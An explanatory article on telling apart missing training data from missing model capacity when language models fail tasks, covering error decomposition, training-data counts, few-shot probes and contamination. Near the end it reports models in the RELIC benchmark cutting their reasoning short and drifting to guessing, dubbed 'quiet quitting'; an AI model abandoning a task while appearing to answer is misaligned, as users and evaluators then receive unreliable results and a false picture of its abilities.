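# Telling missing training data apart from missing capacity when AI models fail tasks

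## Why a model can fail a task

An AI model may fail a task because its training data lacked the relevant material, or because the model is too small or has the wrong design to do the task whatever data it is trained on. Both causes produce the same low score, but the first calls for better data and the second for a different model. The difference matters to people who test models for dangerous abilities or forecast what models will do next, because a developer can often fill a gap in the data sooner than it can build a larger system.

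Meta trained its language model Llama-3 70B on more than 15 trillion tokens (words and pieces of words). BLiMP, a benchmark of English grammar, tests whether a model assigns a higher probability to a correct sentence than to a nearly identical incorrect one, so guessing scores 50%. *Heterogeneity in Formal Linguistic Competence of Language Models* (Renduchintala and Bhatia, 2026) reports that Llama-3 70B scores 84.2% on the whole benchmark but 49.6% on one of its 67 sentence types, in which a reflexive pronoun comes before the name it refers to. For example, "It's herself that Anna criticized" is correct and "It's herself that criticized Anna" is incorrect.

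Such sentences may be so rare on the web that even 15 trillion tokens contain too few of them. The model's design may handle them badly, or the model may have learned a rule of thumb that usually works but fails here. Any of these could explain a score of 49.6%, and scores from other models don't settle which is right. The smaller Llama-3 8B does slightly better, at 55%, and a model with the old GPT-2 design scores about 37% after 100 million tokens of web text and about 36% after 10 billion. Someone with only these numbers could reasonably blame the design.

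The GPT-2 model failed because it lacked examples, not capacity. Renduchintala and Bhatia replaced 1% of its 100 million training tokens with synthetic text that contained about 3,000 sentences of the type it failed on, and its score rose from 37.2% to 78.9%. With only about 30 such sentences, it still reached 72.3%. When they instead replaced 1% of the tokens with untargeted synthetic text, the score was 44.7%. Nobody repeated the experiment on Llama-3 70B, so the evidence that it also lacked examples is indirect, but a network over 500 times the size could very likely learn what the small one learned from 30 sentences.

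A language model is a neural network, and its *parameters* are the adjustable numbers that determine its output. *Pretraining* sets them by having the model predict the next token across a huge collection of text. *Fine-tuning* trains the pretrained model further on a smaller, chosen set. *Prompting* means giving the model text to respond to, and *few-shot examples* are worked examples placed in that text. *Chain-of-thought* is reasoning that the model writes out before its answer. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, separates methods that train a model from methods that act while it answers a request. Only training changes the parameters, so if a new prompt turns a failure into a pass, the parameters already contained whatever the prompt did not supply.

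### The possible causes

*Exposure* is how often, and in what form, material relevant to a task appeared in the training data. Missing exposure does the most harm when there is no rule to infer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of birthdays, where knowing a thousand doesn't help with the next. The paper proves that a model fresh from pretraining, if its probabilities are well calibrated, will state falsehoods at a rate roughly no lower than the share of such facts that appeared exactly once in training. If 20% of the birthdays appeared once, the expected error rate on birthdays is at least about 20%. Missing exposure does less harm in grammar, because a few dozen sentences can convey a rule.

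A model can also have too few parameters to store what was in its training data. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, gave models the opening of a Wikipedia passage and checked whether they could supply the fact that came next. Among Google's Gemma 3 models, the share of facts that a model failed to show it had stored was 85% for the version with 1 billion parameters and 23% for the version with 27 billion. This suggests that size explains the difference but does not prove it, because the comparison does not hold the training data fixed.

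An *architectural limit* comes from a model's design, not from its size alone. Kalai and colleagues illustrate it with the trigram model, a standard design of the 1980s and 1990s that predicts each word from the two words before it. Suppose a trigram model has to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" and the same sentence with "He". The correct endings are "her mind" and "his mind", but the model's input is "out of" both times, so over the two sentences it must be wrong at least half the time, however much text it was trained on. Modern language models are transformers, which use far more than the two preceding words, but mathematicians have proved limits for them too.

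A model can also fail because training does not find a solution that the model could represent. Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, trained a two-layer transformer on 80,800 four-digit by four-digit multiplication problems. When the training data held only questions and answers, the model learned the outer digits of the answer but not the middle ones, and it solved less than 1% of test problems. A twelve-layer model did no better. The same two-layer design reached 100% when the data at first included the intermediate steps, which the researchers then removed a few at a time until only questions and answers remained. It reached 99% without any written steps when they also trained it to predict the running sum behind each digit.

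*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) attributes the failure instead to writing the numbers as a single line of digits. When the partial products are laid out on a grid, a network that works locally needs only 321 parameters. In both accounts, model size was not the obstacle, but they differ on how far the sequence format is responsible. The 100% result shows that the format makes the solution hard to find, but not impossible.

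*Latent ability* is ability that a trained model has but does not show when asked in the ordinary way, and *elicitation* is getting the model to show it. Calderon and colleagues found that frontier models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro could reproduce 95–98% of the test facts in their original context, but failed to recall 26–34% of the facts when asked directly and 11–12% even when allowed to reason first. The standard was strict, since a model counted as knowing a fact only if it answered four questions about it, two of them in reverse, from the object back to the subject. Even so, reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that the reasoning models had stored but could not directly recall, compared with at most a fifth of those they had not stored. Most rare facts were also stored, although they seem the most likely to be missing from training. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from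 the least-read Wikipedia pages and 99.5% from the most-read, but it directly recalled only 63.3% of the stored facts from the least-read pages, compared with 84.6% from the most-read.

Finally, the test may be at fault. Evaluators usually cap the length of an answer, and a model that reaches the cap before finishing scores zero, even if its work was correct up to that point. *Accuracy Hides How Language Models Fail* (2026) reports that 49 of 450 math outputs from three Qwen models ended without a final answer, as did 5 of 300 from two DeepSeek models. Raising the cap eliminated all five DeepSeek failures. An accuracy score counts all 54 outputs as wrong answers.

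### Approximation, estimation and optimization error

Learning theory has an older way to divide up error, and most of the causes above fit into it. Bottou and Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, write $E(f)$ for the expected error of a predictor $f$ on new examples and compare four predictors. The best possible one is $f^*$. The best that the chosen family of models can express is $f^*_F$. The member of the family that fits the $n$ training examples best is $f_n$, and the one that training actually delivers is $\tilde f_n$. The excess error of the delivered model then splits into three parts, each averaged over possible training sets:

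$$E(\tilde f_n) - E(f^*) = \underbrace{E(f^*_F) - E(f^*)}_{\text{approximation}} + \underbrace{E(f_n) - E(f^*_F)}_{\text{estimation}} + \underbrace{E(\tilde f_n) - E(f_n)}_{\text{optimization}}$$

Approximation error is the error that even the best model in the family would make, whether because it has too few parameters or because of architectural limits. Estimation error comes from training on a finite sample, so it includes errors caused by missing training data. Optimization error occurs when the training procedure doesn't reach the best fit.

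The multiplication experiment shows how to use the split. The two-layer network reached 100% accuracy when trained a different way, so it can represent the solution, and that rules out approximation error. A model short of examples typically does well on those it has seen and badly on new ones. The failing model solved only about 1% of the problems it had trained on, so a shortage of examples is an unlikely cause, which leaves optimization.

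The formula accounts for missing exposure less well than it appears to. Bottou and Bousquet assume that training and test examples come from the same source. That assumption fails if a task is entirely absent from the training data, and Kalai and colleagues list this problem separately, as distribution shift. The formula has no term for latent ability or faulty tests, because it rests on the assumption that the measured error is the right one.

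No one can simply calculate the three error terms for the large language model behind a commercial chatbot, so researchers have to find out by experiment which term dominates. In the traditional account, a larger family of models lowers approximation error and raises estimation error, which would suggest that bigger models always need more data. *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (Jiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reviews newer results that bound the size of a network's weights instead of counting them, and these give guarantees even when parameters outnumber examples. The guarantees it presents for all three terms together apply to networks with a special parallel structure.

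### A counterfactual definition

A model's failure is due to missing data if the same model would pass given a feasible amount of relevant data, and to missing capacity if no such data would help. *Capacity* here means what a model of a given size and design can learn and compute, whatever data it is given. In *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019) made much the same distinction between "dataset weakness" and "model weakness". They proposed telling the two apart by briefly training the model on the failed task, and noted that both can occur together.

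Much depends on what counts as "feasible". Renduchintala and Bhatia tried their remedy on nine sentence types. Eight improved, though two of those stayed below chance. The ninth, another rule about reflexive pronouns, fell from 49.0% to 46.0%. They suspect that it needs many more examples, but they tested nothing above 1% of the training data. The result therefore rules out a shortage that a few thousand sentences would fix in a model of that size, but a larger shortage remains possible. Computing time can also be the limit. In Bottou and Bousquet's analysis, a developer may run out of examples or run out of time to process them, and in the second case extra data alone doesn't help.

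The form of the data matters as much as the amount. A network that fails at multiplication after ordinary training on questions and answers passes when the data also includes worked steps. If worked steps count as relevant data, the network failed because it lacked data. If only questions and answers count, the evidence so far points to a lack of capacity under ordinary training. I see no neutral way to choose between these readings, so anyone diagnosing a failure has to state which kind of data and which training method they allow.

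A report of a failure also has to say which aids the model was allowed. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", with no commentary allowed. In ten trials it answered 2 or 3. DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons in writing, spelled the word out letter by letter and correctly answered 1. The task is hard partly because the model receives the word as a few tokens, such as "D" and "EEP", rather than as letters. R1 also had different training, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of writing things out, but it does show how a ban on written reasoning can cause a failure. Access to tools also affects results. Bai and colleagues point out that some commercial models that multiply correctly may be relying on tools. A correct answer obtained with a calculator is not evidence of what the network can compute unaided.

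Missing training data and missing capacity can both contribute to a single failure. In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) analyze a simplified learner with room for $N$ features, shared among several tasks. They prove that the best such learner keeps the $N$ features with the highest utility, which is the frequency of a task multiplied by the strength of the feature within it. Suppose a common task makes up 90% of the data and has features of strength 1 and 0.25, while a rare task makes up 10% and has one feature of strength 1. The utilities are 0.9, 0.225 and 0.1, so a learner with room for two features uses both for the common task and fails the rare one. Adding room for a third feature would fix the failure. Raising the rare task to 25% of the data would also fix it, because the utilities become 0.75, 0.1875 and 0.25, but the learner would then drop the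 common task's second feature.

More data in the original proportions would never help this learner. Huang and colleagues call an improvement "learnable via data scaling" if a smaller model could match a larger one by training on more of the same mixture, and "learnable via model scaling" if the smaller model would fall short even with unlimited data from that mixture. A richer mixture might still teach the small model a task in the second category.

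They found the same competition when they trained real language models, with 4 million to 4 billion parameters, on text that had invented tasks mixed in at controlled frequencies. Only the larger models learned the rarest tasks. In the smaller ones, updates for ordinary text tended to undo what the model had learned from a rare example before the next one appeared. On one task, a form of modular arithmetic, models within the range tested learned to solve unseen problems only if they were both large and trained on the task often.

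The causes call for different remedies and different tests:

| Cause | Remedy | Kind of test |
|---|---|---|
| Missing exposure | Add relevant data | Search the training data; put the missing facts in the prompt; train briefly on the task |
| Too few parameters | Use a larger model | Compare sizes trained on the same data |
| Architectural limit | Change the design, or allow written reasoning or tools | Prove what the design can and cannot compute |
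| Training missed an available solution | Change the training method or show intermediate steps | Train the same network another way; check its score on the training examples |
| Latent ability | Improve the prompt, allow reasoning, train lightly | Ask for the same thing in several ways |
| Faulty test | Repair the test | Read the failed answers; raise the length limit |

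## Checking what the model saw in training

The most direct test for missing training data is to count the training documents relevant to each test item and see whether the model does better on items with more of them. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) did this for trivia questions in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*. The models they tested are now old, but researchers still use the same method.

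### Counting documents and plotting accuracy

The count depends on what makes a document relevant. For the question "In what city was the poet Dante born?", Kandpal and colleagues counted every document that mentions both Dante and Florence. They found the names with entity-linking software, which maps different forms of a name to one database entry. Processing 2.1 terabytes of text this way took about three weeks on a 128-core machine.

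The count is a rough measure of exposure because a document can mention both names without answering the question. The researchers read one randomly chosen document for each of 300 questions and found that 33% contained the answer and another 27% contained something relevant. They also dropped every question with a count of zero, because the software had probably missed a name. The method therefore compares rare facts with common ones and can't show what happens when a fact is absent from the training data.

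They then grouped the questions by number of relevant documents, in powers of ten, and plotted the average accuracy of each group. The accuracy of BLOOM-176B, an open model with 176 billion parameters, rose from 25% on questions with about 10 relevant documents to more than 55% on those with about 10,000.

To check whether questions about rare facts are simply harder, Kandpal and colleagues measured how well people answered a second set of questions with the relevant Wikipedia text in front of them. People did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, which makes it unlikely that those questions are badly worded or ambiguous. The result doesn't show that rare facts are as easy to memorize as common ones, since the people didn't have to remember anything.

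Changing the training data gives stronger evidence. The researchers trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, a web corpus. They then picked 100 questions from each frequency group, deleted every document relevant to those questions (about 30% of the corpus) and retrained the model on the rest. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents, while both models did badly on questions that had few. The retrained model also trained for 30% fewer steps, which may explain some of the drop, but the missing documents very likely explain most of it.

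### Numbers, images and ciphers

Facts have to come from somewhere, so it is no surprise that exposure matters for trivia. Arithmetic should depend on it less. Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, counted how often each number appears in the Pile, the 800-gigabyte corpus used to train the model GPT-J-6B. They then asked the model questions such as "What is 23 times 18?", with two worked examples in the prompt. A *performance gap* is the difference between a model's score on a task and a reference score. Here it is the difference in accuracy between questions whose first number is among the most frequent 10% and those whose first number is among the least frequent 10%:

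$$\Delta = \text{Acc}(\text{most frequent } 10\%) - \text{Acc}(\text{least frequent } 10\%)$$

The model averaged 35.9% on multiplication, with a gap of 77.6 percentage points between common and rare numbers, and 88.2% on addition, with a gap of 16.8 points. Even the "rare" numbers appeared millions of times in the Pile. Razeghi and colleagues make no causal claim. Small and round numbers are both common in text and easy to multiply, which could also explain the multiplication gap. Size alone doesn't explain why accuracy was over 20 points higher with 24 than with 23, but the study has no check on difficulty like the one for trivia.

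A gap near zero is also hard to interpret, because it can occur whether the model can do the task for almost every number or almost none. With eight worked examples, GPT-J-6B converted decades to years with 99.6% accuracy and showed no gap. It also showed no gap when it converted hours to minutes with no worked examples, though its accuracy was only 1%.

Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, extended the method to 34 models that match images to captions or generate images from text. They counted how often each of 4,029 concepts appeared in five training sets, including an image-caption pair only if a word search found the concept in the caption and tagging software found it in the image. Both checks were necessary because in 5–36% of the pairs, depending on the training set, the caption and the image had no concept in common. Performance on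 a concept rose by a roughly constant amount with each tenfold increase in its count.

The pattern held when the researchers removed the 50 million of the 200 million training images that were most similar to the test images, and again in models trained only on synthetic images and captions. The researchers also built a test from 290 of the rarest concepts, such as the wormsnake and the tropical kingbird. Forty image-caption models scored up to 20 points lower on it than on ImageNet, a standard image test, though the gap was smaller for more capable models. Rare animals can be hard to tell from their relatives, so their rarity in the training data may not explain the whole gap.

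Researchers can control for difficulty by comparing two versions of a task that need the same procedure. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) did this in *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, using shift ciphers, which move every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. People often use a shift of 13 to hide spoilers online, and it is over 100 times more common in web text than a shift of 12. GPT-4 decoded at least 50% of messages with the three most common shifts (1, 3 and 13) and under 3% with any other. Moving a letter 13 places forward or backward gives the same result, which gives that shift a small advantage, but shifts of 1 and 3 don't have it.

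Pig Latin allows a finer comparison because writers disagree about which ending to add to words that begin with a vowel. In the Pile, McCoy and colleagues found 68 cases of "way", 46 of "ay", 26 of "yay", 8 of "hay" and none of "say". The models were generally more accurate at writing the versions that appeared more often.

The answer itself can also be improbable. GPT-4 decoded 51% of shift-13 messages when the answer was an ordinary sentence but only 13% when it was an unlikely string of words. In one case the correct answer said that some names "were chanted", and GPT-4 wrote "changed". McCoy and colleagues explain this with Bayes' rule:

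$$P(\text{output} \mid \text{input}) \propto P(\text{input} \mid \text{output})\, P(\text{output})$$

The first factor on the right measures how well an answer fits the coded message, and the second measures how common that answer is as text. If the model estimates the fit imprecisely, it favors common text. A model can therefore fail an item even when its training included many examples of the task.

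McCoy and colleagues claim that rare tasks are harder for language models, not impossible, and later results support them. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), the same researchers tested OpenAI's o1, which reasons in writing before it answers. On the original tests, o1 did about equally well on the common and rare versions, but an easy test can hide the effect of how often a model saw a task in training. The difference came back with harder items, such as lists of words that all begin with "i", which o1 sorted better into alphabetical order than into reverse order. When it formed acronyms, its accuracy was 100% on the common version and 99.9% on the rare one, but it wrote far more reasoning for the rare one.

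*Strategy-Induct* (2026) reports that prompts with an explicit decoding strategy help most on the less common shifts, although GPT-4o did worse with them at a shift of 10. If such a prompt works, the model already had the capacity to do the task.

### Open corpora and tracing tools

Few outsiders can run these counts on a commercial model. In *Language model developers should report train-test overlap*, Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) examined the main models of 30 developers as of September 2024. Four had open training data, and for five more the developers had published figures on how much test material appeared in training. For the rest, developers had released too little information to judge the overlap.

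Checking the training data matters when a model passes a test as well as when it fails, because the test itself may have leaked into the data. Zhang and colleagues cite a check in which GPT-4 solved ten out of ten programming problems from before 2021 and none of the more recent ones. Researchers can look for leaks without access to the training data, for example by giving a model the start of a test item and checking whether it completes the rest. But a developer can train a model not to reveal such text, and some of these methods detect only items that appeared often in the training data.

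Another option is to count relevant documents in an open corpus and assume that the closed one is similar. Kandpal and colleagues did this for GPT-3. The assumption is reasonable for trivia, since ranking the questions by number of relevant documents gave nearly the same order in five open corpora, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.97. The assumption fails for material that a developer bought, wrote or filtered out.

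Researchers can check directly what a fully open model saw in training. The Allen Institute for AI publishes all the training data for its OLMo models, and *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that searches it. The data for OLMo-2-32B-Instruct contains 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. The tool uses an index that sorts every position in the corpus alphabetically by the text that follows it, so it can find a phrase without scanning the whole corpus. For each starting point in the model's answer, it finds the longest passage that also appears word for word in the training data. It keeps the passages that are long or contain unusual words and shows up to ten documents for each. The search takes about 4.5 seconds for a typical answer. When OLMo solved a problem from a mathematics competition, the tool found one line of its calculation word for word in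 the training data.

The paper warns that a match doesn't show that the document caused the output. The tool also starts from what the model wrote, which for a failed task is the wrong answer. Testing for missing exposure requires searching for the right answer instead. The underlying index, infini-gram, makes this possible because it can count how often any phrase occurs.

Exact matching misses reworded text. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables and functions. OLMoTrace did better than a rival method on snippets of 7 tokens, but on snippets longer than 15 tokens it fell about 30 to 45 points behind on a measure of how highly each method ranked the true source. Finding nothing in an exact search is therefore weak evidence that the model never saw the idea.

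Tracing is also less useful when a task calls for judgment. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) traced OLMo-2-32B's answers to moral questions in several languages and found little word-for-word overlap with the training data. Of the tokens that matched, 86% were in the model's intermediate reasoning and only about 1% in its decisions.

### The reversal curse

A count like Kandpal's would give "Who is Tom Cruise's mother?" and "Who is Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son?" the same number of relevant documents, because it counts every document that mentions both people. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 for the parents of 1,000 celebrities, and it succeeded 79% of the time. When they gave it the parents it had named and asked for the child, it succeeded 33% of the time.

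Nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order appeared in GPT-4's training data, so Berglund and colleagues ran a controlled test with invented people. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on facts such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", with 30 paraphrases of each. When the training text always put the description before the name, the largest model gave the right name for 96.7% of descriptions. When the name always came first, it never produced the right name from the description, and it gave that name no higher probability than a random name. Larger models, a bigger dataset and extra facts shown in both orders made no difference. Models can easily reverse such a fact when it is in the prompt, so they are able to make the inference.

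Training on reversed text helps with reversal tasks, even though the failure of thirty paraphrases and a 500-fold increase in model size looks like a limit on capacity. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on each text twice, once forward and once backward, while keeping chosen phrases such as names intact. With the same amount of computing, these models did far better on reversal tasks than ordinary ones. The reversed text contained no new facts, but it presented the existing ones in the order that the questions needed.

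*An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) attributes part of the problem to the training objective, which is compatible with attributing it to missing data. A model trained on next-token prediction learns to predict later words from earlier ones, so reversing the text changes which words it learns to predict from which. As with multiplication, whether the failure counts as a problem with the data or with the training method depends on which remedies are allowed.

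Later evidence suggests that models often store these facts even when they can't answer the reverse question. Calderon and colleagues found that models were worse at reverse questions than direct ones when they had to produce the answer, but no worse when they could choose it from a list. They conclude that the problem is recall. But a list includes Tom Cruise's name, so the model can work forward from him to his mother. The result shows that the fact is stored, but not that the model has a usable link from mother to son.

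### Stored facts and question formats

The format of a question can matter as much as the order of the names. In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) tracked 230 simple facts, such as the capital of France, across 105 versions of OLMo-3-7B saved during training. They asked about each fact in six formats, including open questions, multiple choice and true-or-false statements. If all formats drew on a single store of facts, a model that could retrieve a fact in one format should also retrieve it in any other format it could generally handle.

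In 47.9% of 1,031 cases, the fact had not become available in the second format by the expected point in training. For a model with 32 billion parameters, the figure was 50.3%, though it fell to 33.5% under a stricter standard for what counts as retrieving a fact. Some of these facts may have become available later, so the figures don't measure permanent failures.

This comparison holds the model, the fact and the training data fixed, so the total number of documents about the fact can't explain why one format works and another doesn't. The number of documents that present the fact in each format might explain it, but Elhelo and colleagues leave that question open.

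When a model could produce a fact, for instance by filling in a blank, it could also retrieve the fact in other formats in 40–90% of cases. When it could only pick the right option or judge a statement, the range was 3–42%. Both ranges exclude cases where the second format was a true-or-false statement, for which rates were higher. Answering a multiple-choice question correctly is therefore weak evidence that the model can use the fact elsewhere.

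Elhelo and colleagues also found small groups of components inside the networks that mattered for one fact in one format. In OLMo-2-7B, switching off such a group cut accuracy on that combination by 29–89% for facts about official languages. Accuracy on other facts, and on the same fact in other formats, changed by at most 8%. Switching off the relevant group had less effect when models reasoned in writing first. In Gemma-2-9B, it cut accuracy by 20–72% when the model answered directly and by 12–30% when it reasoned first. This may partly explain why reasoning recovers facts that a model can't recall directly.

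A frequency-accuracy curve based on ordinary questions reflects both storage and recall, which can vary separately. Calderon and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro had stored facts from little-read Wikipedia pages almost as often as facts from popular ones, but recalled them directly much less often. Page views are only a stand-in for training counts, but a rising curve for a model like this probably reflects easier recall more than better storage. The rare facts it misses may still have been in its training data.

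### What counts as a clear result

The clearest evidence against missing training data is a model failing on heavily covered material that another model trained on the same data gets right. In the BLOOM family, for example, the 176-billion-parameter model was over four times as accurate as the 560-million-parameter model on questions with more than 100,000 relevant documents. Even if only a third of those documents contained the answer, the small model had over 30,000 documents to learn it from. A shortage of documents is therefore very unlikely to explain the gap, and too few parameters is a much better explanation. Ruling out a recall failure would also require checking that the documents present the facts in the order and format of the test, and asking the small model in other ways.

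The clearest evidence of missing exposure is that success rises with exposure while model size and task difficulty stay fixed, and changes when someone changes the training data. Kandpal and colleagues' deletion experiment comes close to meeting this standard. Other experiments test the link between exposure and success by adding rare material at controlled rates, and developers rely on the same link when they filter hazardous documents out of pretraining data. A correlation without an intervention is weaker evidence, but a comparison like the one between shifts of 12 and 13 removes much of the doubt about whether difficulty explains the result.

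Even a clear result may not point to a practical remedy. BLOOM-176B gained about 30 points as the number of relevant documents rose a thousandfold, but collecting that many documents about every obscure fact is not realistic. Kandpal and colleagues also estimated how large a BLOOM model would have to be to match people on rare facts. Their paper gives 10<sup>15</sup> parameters in one place and more than 10<sup>18</sup> in another. The results for Gemini 3 Pro suggest that both figures were far too high, although its test and training data were different.

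## Supplying the missing information in the prompt

Few outsiders can search a model's training data, but anyone who can prompt the model can supply information it may have missed. A *few-shot probe* puts the rule, the facts or some worked examples in the prompt and leaves the parameters unchanged. If a model that failed now passes, it lacked either information or a clear idea of the task. If it still fails, a lack of capacity becomes more likely, but the prompt may also have been too long, confusing or incomplete.

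### The nested-sentence study

A couple of examples in the prompt can substantially change a diagnosis, as a dispute over how models handle English grammar shows. In *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans*, Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues (2021) tested four sizes of GPT-2 on sentences with one clause inside another. In "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are red", "holds" must agree with "man" and "are" with "keys". They checked whether each model gave the right form of each verb a higher probability than the wrong one.

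The models made almost no errors on the inner verb when the sentence had no phrase like "near the cabinet". Adding such a phrase made them do worse than chance on that verb when a singular subject stood between two plural nouns, as in "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds". People had stayed above chance on such sentences in an earlier experiment, so Lakretz and colleagues concluded that transformers are poor at processing nested structure.

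The researcher Andrew Lampinen pointed out that the human subjects had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models were given only the test sentences (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024, *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*). He gave comparable practice to two versions of the language model Chinchilla, with 7 billion and 70 billion parameters, by putting two or eight example sentences in the prompt. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (Lappin, 2026) reports that with two examples the smaller model did at least as well as people and the larger one beat them on almost every structure. Both models did better with eight examples.

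A model can't learn English grammar from two sentences, so Chinchilla must already have learned how to make these verbs agree. The result doesn't show that GPT-2 had learned it too, because even the smaller Chinchilla is several times the size of the largest GPT-2. Giving GPT-2 the same prompts would show how much of the improvement came from the examples and how much from size.

### Running a probe

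One successful prompt proves little about the cause of a failure, because the improvement may come from something other than the information in the examples. A careful tester varies the number of examples, say from none to 32, and repeats each step with different examples and wording. The tester also compares the real examples with altered ones:

| Examples in the prompt | What an improvement over no examples suggests |
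|---|---|
| Unrelated text, paired with the task's possible answers | Seeing the format and the possible answers is enough |
| Real inputs with random answers | The model recognizes a task it already knows |
| Real inputs with arbitrary symbols as answers | The model learns from the prompt which symbol goes with which kind of input |
| Real inputs with the answers swapped, where the swapped answer counts as correct | The model can follow the examples even when they contradict its training |

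### Recognizing a task and learning a new one

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested six language models, with 774 million to 175 billion parameters, on 26 sets of classification and multiple-choice questions. Replacing the correct answers in the prompt's 16 examples with random ones lowered scores by only 0 to 5 percentage points.

Other changes lowered scores more. In most set-ups, scores fell by 3 to 16 points when the example inputs came from unrelated text, and by 5 to 16 points when random English words replaced the possible answers and the model had to predict the answer from the input. Using more than eight examples barely helped. Apparently, the examples showed what kind of text and answers the task involved, and the models then did a task they had already learned.

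Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, call this *task recognition* and distinguish it from *task learning*, in which a model learns a new link between inputs and answers from the prompt. They tested models from three families on 16 classification tasks, using prompts whose examples had correct answers, random answers, or symbols such as 0 and 1 as answers. They reassigned the symbols for each prompt, so the training data could not reveal what a symbol meant.

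With random answers, accuracy was about the same regardless of model size or number of examples. Even models with 350 million parameters beat guessing by 5 to 10 points after eight examples. With symbols, small models gained little from extra examples, but large ones kept improving. Given 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models did as well with symbols as with ordinary answers.

A few-shot probe tests both whether a model can do the task and whether it can learn from a prompt. A small model that can't pick up a new rule from examples in the prompt may still be able to learn it through training.

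A model could pass the symbol test without learning a whole new task. It could recognize a positive film review from its training and use the examples only to learn that "positive" is now "1". *Can In-context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-distribution Tasks?* (2024) argues that such results may arise this way, and Pan and colleagues accept the possibility. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) offers some evidence that recognition and learning are separate inside the network. It traces them to different attention heads, the parts of a transformer that carry information from one position in the text to another.

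Results with swapped labels are mixed. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that small models adopted swapped labels in 51.6% of answers on one set of film reviews and 52.6% on another, about what guessing would give. The paper also stresses that no answer matched both the true label and the swapped one, but no answer could, because the two labels are opposites. In *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025), by contrast, every model, including those with little more than a billion parameters, learned swapped labels on tasks where the answer depends on a given text.

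Failing when the answers are swapped is weak evidence that a model lacks capacity. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) describes a puzzle about whether a series of steps leads back to the start. When "yes" and "no" were swapped, prompting alone gave very poor results, but fine-tuning gave much better ones. Testers can also avoid a conflict with training by replacing the names of objects with placeholders, so that only the examples define the task, as in a test for image models in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026).

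### Tasks that leaked into training

Few-shot scores can also mislead when a model's training data contained examples of the task, even if it contained none of the test items. This is called *task contamination*. In *Task Contamination*, Li and Flanigan (2024) looked for it by comparing the performance of 12 models on datasets released before and after developers collected each model's training data. For each of 16 classification tasks, they checked whether the model beat a baseline that always gives the most common answer.

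Models were far more likely to beat the baseline on the older datasets. On newer ones with no sign of leaked examples, they rarely beat it by a statistically significant margin, even with examples in the prompt. Models fine-tuned for each task did no worse on the newer datasets, so the gap is probably not due to newer tasks being harder.

Li and Flanigan also tested the models on turning questions into database queries. Models that reproduced more of the dataset's answers word for word scored higher, with a correlation of 0.88. This is weaker evidence of a leak than it looks, because an accurate model will sometimes write the same query as the dataset without having seen the dataset.

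These models date from 2020 to 2023, and current ones can do many tasks that are newer than their training data. Contamination still complicates diagnosis in two ways. First, if examples in the prompt turn a failure into a pass on an old benchmark, they may only have helped the model recall examples from its training data. Second, contamination inflates reference scores. A model may pass a leaked task and fail a comparable new one, and the gap then looks like a missing ability when it actually comes from the inflated score.

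### RELIC: grammars no model has seen

Researchers can rule out leaks by making new test material. In *RELIC*, Petty, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave models a randomly generated grammar and asked whether it could produce a given string of symbols. The grammars are context-free, meaning each rule replaces a single symbol regardless of the symbols around it. Suppose the rules turn S into A B, A into C D, and B into E F, and then turn C, D, E and F into "t43", "t51", "t66" and "t72". The grammar can produce "t43 t51 t66 t72" but not the same string with the first two symbols reversed.

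The benchmark has 200 grammars, each with up to 500 rules for combining symbols, and strings of up to 50 symbols. The prompt contains the full grammar but no worked examples. Petty, Hu and colleagues left examples out because a model might use them to learn which symbols tend to occur together in valid strings, and so do better without applying the rules.

Eight models were tested in April and May 2025 on a task where guessing scores 50%. OpenAI's o3 did best at 70.4%, GPT-4.1-mini scored 63.4%, and three small open models scored 48–49%. Some models were highly accurate on small grammars, but all of them fell to about chance as the number of combining rules approached 500.

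The prompt contained every fact the models needed, so missing facts can't explain these failures, but the failures don't establish missing capacity either. A transformer very probably can't solve the problem in a single pass, and the written reasoning it needs grows faster than the length of the string. Yet the models' reasoning peaked at roughly 10% of the allowed length and then got shorter as the strings got longer. GPT-5's classification of the GPT-4.1 models' written reasoning showed a shift from applying the rules to guessing. OpenAI hides o3's reasoning, so the only evidence for that model is how much it reasoned.

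These models might have done better on long strings if they had kept applying the rules. Petty, Hu and colleagues call the failures "quiet quitting", but they didn't test whether a model made to continue would reach the right answer. They did test whether the two smallest Gemma 3 models had trouble understanding the question, by fine-tuning them on grammars, strings and correct answers. The models didn't improve significantly, which suggests that understanding the question wasn't the problem.

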